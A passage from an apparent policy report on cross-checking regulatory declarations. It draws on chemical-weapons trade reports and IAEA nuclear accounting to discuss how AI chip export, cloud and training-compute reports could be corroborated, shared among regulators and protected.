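- Someone enters the wrong unit. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) began to allow totals for Schedule 3 chemicals in kilotonnes, which makes an error of a factor of 1,000 easier to commit (though also easier to spot).

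Members also had no agreed definition of "import" and "export" until 2008, eleven years after the treaty took effect, according to the WTO. They then agreed that, for these declarations, the terms refer to the physical movement of a chemical from one country to another, excluding transit through a third. The decision was meant to reduce discrepancies, but it didn't end them. In 2022 the OPCW was still issuing guidance on how to find their causes, along with a standard form for governments' replies.

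There seems to be no public case in which a mismatch between two countries' declarations exposed a secret weapons program. The OPCW's long-running doubts about Syria's chemical weapons declaration came mainly from inspectors' samples, interviews and document reviews. The trade declarations may still deter some diversion, because a company that sends chemicals to a false destination risks creating a mismatch that both governments will ask about.

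### Nuclear material

The IAEA has the most demanding system of the three. Under its standard safeguards agreement, a country must report changes in its stock of nuclear material within 30 days after the end of the month in which they occur. When material moves between countries, the IAEA can compare the sender's report with the receiver's. It also sends inspectors to measure the material.

Some nuclear material comes in separate items, such as fuel assemblies with serial numbers. Inspectors count these, and the count should be exact. Powders and liquids are harder to check because every measurement has some error.

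Suppose a plant ships 100 kg of plutonium, measured with a standard error of 0.3 kg, and the receiver measures 99.1 kg with a standard error of 0.4 kg. The combined standard error is:

√(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 kg

The difference of 0.9 kg is 1.8 standard errors. With a cutoff of two standard errors, officials would accept it as measurement error.

If the same thing happens with ten shipments, the total difference is 9 kg. That is more than the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kg, roughly the amount of plutonium someone might need for a bomb. If the measurement errors are independent, the combined standard error for ten shipments is only about 1.6 kg, so 9 kg is much more than chance would likely explain. But if the receiver's scale is wrong by the same amount each time, the errors don't cancel, and the difference could have an innocent cause. Officials therefore have to add up small differences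 over time and check whether the instruments have consistent errors.

Each plant also has to balance its own account:

Unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

This is similar to the chip balance, except that someone physically measures the opening and closing stocks. Measurement error is still a problem at large plants. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, is designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. The IAEA normally assumes a measurement error of about 1% for this type of plant, which comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Monthly balances help to reveal a sudden theft, because the error for one month is much smaller, but a thief who took a little each month would be harder to catch.

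Large discrepancies have usually had mundane causes. In 1994 it emerged that about 70 kg of plutonium had built up inside the equipment of a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan. The operator had to clean out and remeasure the equipment to account for it. In 2003 Japanese officials announced that a reprocessing plant on the same site had a shortfall of 206 kg, accumulated over about 25 years. They later reduced the figure to 59 kg after working out how much plutonium had gone into waste or decayed.

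At the Thorp reprocessing plant in England in 2005, a gap between the amount of material expected from the fuel records and the amount measured in the plant helped staff find a leak that nobody had tried to hide. A broken pipe had leaked liquid containing about 160 kg of plutonium into a sealed concrete room for months.

The clearest case of apparent concealment involved North Korea. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. IAEA scientists compared this declaration with physical traces in samples of plutonium and waste, which are much harder to alter than a ledger, and concluded that there had been several operations over a longer period.

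A transfer can go completely unrecorded when only one country has to report it. Iran imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium compounds from China in 1991 without declaring them to the IAEA, and acknowledged the import only in 2003. China had not yet joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, so it had no duty under the treaty to report the sale.

### What carries over to AI chips

Chips, like nuclear fuel assemblies but unlike plutonium solution, are separate objects with serial numbers, so the chip balance needs no allowance for measurement error. But sellers and data centers both have to list those serial numbers, and the new US export reports don't seem to require them.

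Experience with EMIR suggests that one party should create the identifier and the other should copy it, ideally by scanning a label. The LEI could be the shared customer identifier that pooled cloud reports need, since the system can also record parent companies, but it wouldn't reveal an owner who hides behind a front company.

Officials should also settle the format and definitions before they collect much data. For chips, they would need to decide when a sale counts and how to report chips that pass through a third country. Reports of individual shipments would be far more useful than annual totals.

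Even then, a high rate of mismatches in the early years would be weak evidence of cheating. The rate might fall faster in AI oversight than it did under EMIR, because a few companies make most of the chips and own most of the computing power. Smaller cloud companies and resellers would probably take longest to reduce their mismatches.

The nuclear approach is much harder to apply to computation. When the books at Tokai didn't balance, workers could open the equipment and measure what was inside. A data center has no stock of past operations to measure. If its records for March leave 10²⁶ FLOP unexplained, inspectors who arrive in June can count every chip and still not know what the chips did in March. They would need evidence saved at the time, such as power readings, job logs or checkpoints, and a developer with something to hide has little reason to keep that evidence unless a rule requires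 it.

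## What does the overlap cost, and could one filing serve several regulators?

Requiring both parties to a derivatives trade to report it is most expensive when their reports disagree, because someone has to find out why. AI companies could face similar costs as governments add reporting duties. Many second reports give officials no new evidence, but one that does may be worth its cost.

### Duplication and corroboration

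*Duplication* means that one party tells several authorities the same fact. *Corroboration* means that different parties report the same fact from their own records.

Suppose a developer tells the European Commission that it trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and gives New York regulators the same figure. The second filing adds no information about the training run, and if the developer lied, both regulators have the same false number. But if the developer's cloud provider separately reports billing it for 208 million H100-hours, regulators can check the developer's figure, because at 40% utilization that many hours come to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

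Duplicate filings have some value. Each authority can act on its own copy without waiting for another to share, and mismatched figures may expose a company that lies carelessly, though not one that sends every authority the same false figures.

The number of companies that hold a record doesn't settle which kind of overlap it is:

| Records | Kind of overlap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's incident reports to California and New York | Duplication | One company describes one event twice |
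| A data center's customer check and the exporter's copy of it | Duplication in effect | The exporter may have no source of its own |
| An exporter's monthly report and a Malaysian data center's planned disclosure of imported GPUs | Corroboration | The seller and the recipient each count the chips |
| A data center's license application and its customer's EU documentation | Corroboration | The operator knows the chips, and the developer knows the training run |

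A government that cuts duplicate reports saves companies money and loses little evidence, but if it cuts reports that corroborate one another, it also loses the ability to catch a false one.

### What do the official estimates cover?

In its September 2024 proposal on developers and clusters, Commerce estimated that no more than 15 companies would exceed the reporting thresholds and that they would together spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting. That is about 333 hours per company, or 83 hours per quarterly report. At an assumed $150 an hour, the whole industry would have spent $750,000 a year, around half a percent of the $140 million it might cost to rent the compute for a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

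Even if the true figure were ten times higher, cost alone would be a weak argument against that proposal. The estimate is uncertain because Commerce planned to send companies follow-up questions, and the work would have depended on how many it asked.

The January 2024 proposal on cloud customers covered all foreign customers of American cloud providers, including those who rented one ordinary server. A hypothetical provider with 200,000 such customers, spending 15 minutes on each, would need 50,000 hours for the checks, ten times Commerce's estimate for all the developers and cluster owners together. Most of that time would go to checking customers who could never train a large model.

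In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to Commerce, Heim and Egan (2023) recommended checking only customers above a high computing threshold. Their scheme would also leave out cloud services that don't use advanced AI chips. They think these services make up most cloud use.

Under the remote-access rule, an operator or exporter that needs a license has to apply to BIS. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) estimates a burden of 29.7 minutes for the agency's standard application form, which BIS uses for many kinds of goods. That may be enough time to enter names and quantities, but it is a poor guide to the effort needed to find out who a data center's customers work for.

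### One shipment, four companies

Suppose an American server maker sells 5,000 H100s to a data center in Norway. The data center will rent 1,000 of them to a German software company, which will use them to train a chatbot for a Chinese airline. Together, the 1,000 chips have about 15.8 million TPP, which is over the rule's threshold of 12 million. The restricted company is the airline, which doesn't rent any of the chips itself.

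Each company has some of the work:

1. The server maker asks the data center for its customer checks, including who owns each customer. Sheppard explains that the ownership question is there to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spinoffs. If the server maker ships without a license, its warning about later changes has to explain that whoever puts the chips to a restricted use must get the license, according to Jones Day.
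2. The data center asks the German company about its owners and about the companies it trains models for. It also has to track how much computing power restricted companies can use at its linked sites.
3. The German company asks its own customers where their parent companies are headquartered. It has bought no American chips, but it may have to answer or lose its computing power.
4. The Chinese airline tells the German company who owns it.

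Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) recommends asking who ultimately benefits from the computing as well as who signed the contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says getting the answer may require changing both the customer's own terms of service and its contract with the data center.

If the server maker learns about the airline before the sale, it needs the license. After the sale, the data center needs it. If the data center was providing this service before the rule came out, it must have a license by 17 February 2027.

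That deadline is tight. An executive order from 1995 gives US agencies up to 90 days to resolve an ordinary license application or refer it to the president, so an operator that applied on 10 December 2026 might still be waiting on 10 March. BIS is also taking comments on the rule until 19 January, so it will have only 29 days after that to clear up any confusion before existing services need their licenses.

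All four companies have now spent time on one fact, the location of the airline's headquarters, which only the airline knew firsthand. Unless one of the others searches a company register, officials get four records that all rely on what the airline said.

The work also multiplies when a customer has several suppliers. If the Norwegian data center buys from six suppliers, all six may ask it for the same customer checks, perhaps on six different forms. BIS once handled this better through its program for approved data centers. It could vet an operator once, and suppliers could then ship to that operator without separate licenses. The National Law Review reports that the November rule removed this program but kept the general one for approved end users, so BIS could presumably build a replacement on that.

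Relying on one approval is risky because if BIS approved a dishonest operator, every supplier would share its mistake. But six suppliers that copied the same false statement would also share a mistake, and they would pay more than if they had relied on one approval.

BIS already asks for some of the same information in license applications. Its January 2026 terms for certain chips bound for China require the applicant to list remote users that are located in, or have parent companies in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The remote-access rule uses a longer list of countries that includes all eight. A company could run one ownership check against the longer list and filter the results for the license application. This would be easier if BIS used the same definitions and accepted the same spreadsheet for both.

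### Industry's complaints and Commerce's answers

Chip companies have objected more to the design of the controls than to the forms. In April 2025 the American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), called the AI Diffusion Rule "poorly calibrated" and said it did not draw on accurate data and industry expertise. The Commerce Department had claimed that the rule would not affect the vast majority of AI technology. SIA replied that the rule would impose worldwide licensing on mainstream products, regardless of their use or the size of the cluster, and that it also covered consumer products and older chips.

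SIA represents companies that lose sales when export controls tighten, so it had an interest in making this argument. But its point about small clusters is a good one, because a rule that covers every cluster requires many reports on computers that have nothing to do with large training runs.

Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster says the announcement came amid protests from industry and American allies, though this doesn't show which protests mattered. The replacement addresses only part of SIA's complaint. The new data center control has a threshold and applies only when restricted companies get the computing power, but WilmerHale notes that the separate license requirement for five countries applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips.

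Companies don't always ask for fewer duties. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) says BIS added its checks on chip designers in response to public requests. A foundry may well prefer a detailed procedure to a vague duty it might break by accident.

Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment especially on the remote-access rule's threshold and its method for adding up computing power at linked sites. Both affect cost, because fewer operators would need licenses if the threshold were higher, and a clear method would save each operator from having to invent its own.

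Companies may also be unsure which agency to persuade. In its announcement, BIS described the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

### Accepting a report made to someone else

The simplest way to cut duplication is for one authority to accept compliance with another's rules. California's SB 53 allows this for safety incident reporting. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and California will treat it as meeting the state's reporting duty for as long as it follows that standard.

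The provision covers only incident reports, and it has no effect until a suitable federal standard exists and the office designates it. That standard doesn't have to require a report to California, so the developer could avoid a filing and the state could lose the information unless the federal government passed it on. Officials who accept another authority's rule but still want to compare records therefore also need access to the report.

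New York's RAISE Act is close enough to SB 53 that a developer can reuse much of what it writes for California. An incident report written within New York's 72 hours would also meet California's 15-day limit. But the developer still has to file separately in each state, check both definitions of an incident, and keep both authorities up to date.

Illinois's audits under SB 315 could reduce the work further after they begin in 2028. If California and New York accepted the same audit report, one auditor could check a developer's records for all three states. The audit would have to cover each state's requirements, and each state would have to trust an auditor it had not chosen.

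Cybersecurity shows what happens when governments wait too long to coordinate reporting rules. In 2023 a council led by the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies, plus seven proposed ones. A hospital or bank could have to report one attack to several agencies, with different deadlines and definitions of an incident. The council recommended a model definition, model deadlines and a common form, and suggested that the government look into a single website for filing.

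A 2022 federal law on cyber incidents already allowed one report to serve two agencies in some cases. A company doesn't have to report separately to the federal cybersecurity agency if it has given substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar timeframe. The two agencies must have an agreement and a way to share the report. This is better for officials than SB 53's version because the company files once and both agencies get the information.

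The European Commission went further in November 2025 and proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws on cybersecurity, personal data and finance. A company would file through one system run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the system would send the report to each authority that needs it. The laws and authorities would stay separate.

AI oversight has far fewer reporting duties than cybersecurity, so a common format would be easier to agree on now than after 22 agencies have built their own. Cyber incident rules mostly require one victim to describe one attack, so merging those reports removes duplication. But merging the chip seller's, cloud provider's and developer's reports into a single filing would remove corroboration, because one company would supply all three figures. A sensible joint system would let each company file once and share that filing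 among several regulators, while still requiring separate reports from all three.

### What would a joint system need?

The records would need shared identifiers, or officials couldn't tell which ones to compare.

| Identifier for | Who could create it | Who would copy it |
|---|---|---|
| A chip | The chip maker, as a serial number | Server makers, exporters and data centers |
| A cluster | A public register, when the operator first reports the cluster | Cloud providers and developers |
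| A customer | The existing LEI system for companies | Exporters, cloud providers and developers |

In the earlier example of a Chinese developer that rented 10,000 H100s in Norway, a shared cluster number would show that the two files described the same computing. The cloud provider would report 21 million chip-hours on that cluster, the developer would declare 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on it, and the official could check one figure against the other.

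A common format also has to work for laws that count computation differently. The best solution is probably to ask developers for the parts of a run instead of one total. Each regulator can then add up the parts that its law includes:

| Part of the work | FLOP | Counted by the EU | Counted by California, on a narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| Generating artificial training data | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
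| Reinforcement learning | 0.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| Total | | 1.18 × 10²⁶ | 9.8 × 10²⁵ |

The developer fills in one form, and the Commission sees a model well above its threshold while California sees one just below its own. Neither has to change its law, and an official who compares the two totals can see why they differ.

The authorities would also need legal permission to exchange records. Some already have it. California can pass incident reports to the federal government, and the EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. Confidential US export records are harder to share, and a standing agreement would be much more practical than deciding for each file whether sharing it is in the national interest.

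Finally, an office or auditor has to compare the records, and it has to get the cloud provider's list directly from the provider. An auditor hired by the developer could check the developer's declarations against the cloud bills the developer hands over, but wouldn't see any bill left out.

### Comparing without pooling everything

Heim and Egan describe smaller steps that would need much less data. Cloud companies could tell Commerce every six months how much computing they had contracted to each region. These totals wouldn't identify customers, but a sudden rise in small rentals from China could be a reason to look for compute structuring. Heim and Egan expect little extra work because providers probably track this already. They add that sending information only from companies to the government could help with competition law.

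To find customers who use several clouds, they suggest *private set intersection*, a method for finding the names that appear on two lists without revealing the rest. One common version works like this:

1. Two providers convert each customer's identifier into a number, h, using the same public formula.
2. Provider A raises each of its numbers to a secret power, a, and sends the results to B. Provider B does the same with its own secret power, b.
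3. Each provider raises the numbers it received to its own secret power.

A customer on both lists ends up with the same code, because (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ. The providers keep only the remainders after dividing by a very large prime number, which makes it impractical to work backwards to h. They can see which codes match but can't read the other names.

This protects honest providers from each other fairly well, but a dishonest one could add a rival's likely customers to its own list and see which match. A public body could reduce the risk by checking each list against real bills. Like other kinds of pooling, the method also depends on shared identifiers.

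The choice of lists matters as much as the encryption. Heim and Egan focus on customers who are close to the reporting threshold at one provider and use significant amounts elsewhere. Lists of only those customers could miss the one in the earlier example, who stayed below half the threshold at each of three providers.

### Secrets, theft and surveillance

Even a database without code or model parameters would interest foreign governments as well as competitors, since a list of clusters can show where a country's computing power is. Each regulator could see only the fields it needs, and the comparing office could return a short answer such as "consistent" or "ask for an explanation". That would keep companies' full data from most officials, but not from a thief who broke into the comparing office.

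In 2015 the US government's personnel office revealed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people. One way to limit the damage from a similar theft is to leave the records where they are. The comparing office could ask a provider about one customer over one period, and delete the answer once it had explained any difference. Each query would take longer, but a thief would find only the open cases.

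Providers could keep the detailed records and send them only on request. Keeping them for about three years would leave a trail of runs carried out in stages. Providers already hold much of this information for billing, so leaving the records with them would create less new risk than giving the government a second copy.

Heim and Egan argue that controls on cloud computing don't require privacy trade-offs, because providers already collect information about usage. This slightly overstates the case, since a company may be happy for its cloud provider to count its chip-hours and still object to the government comparing that count with its other suppliers' records. Their high threshold is a better response to privacy concerns. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $140 million, so the system would cover large organizations and hardly any private individuals. Lower thresholds meant to catch divided runs would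 bring in universities and smaller companies, which would weaken this argument.

Foreign companies may also object to sending customer records to American officials, directly or through a supplier. The remote-access rule relies partly on pressuring foreign governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new license requirements. For the five countries that now need licenses, BIS will also consider how well each government coordinates with it on enforcement, according to the National Law Review. This gives governments a reason to share information, and perhaps also to buy chips elsewhere.

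Heim and Egan warned in 2023 that if the United States acted alone, customers might move to less regulated countries and cloud companies might follow them. They wanted the Commerce and State Departments to seek common rules with other governments. Those governments will probably expect something in return for their data centers' records. Malaysia, for example, has already asked for a list of Nvidia's importers.
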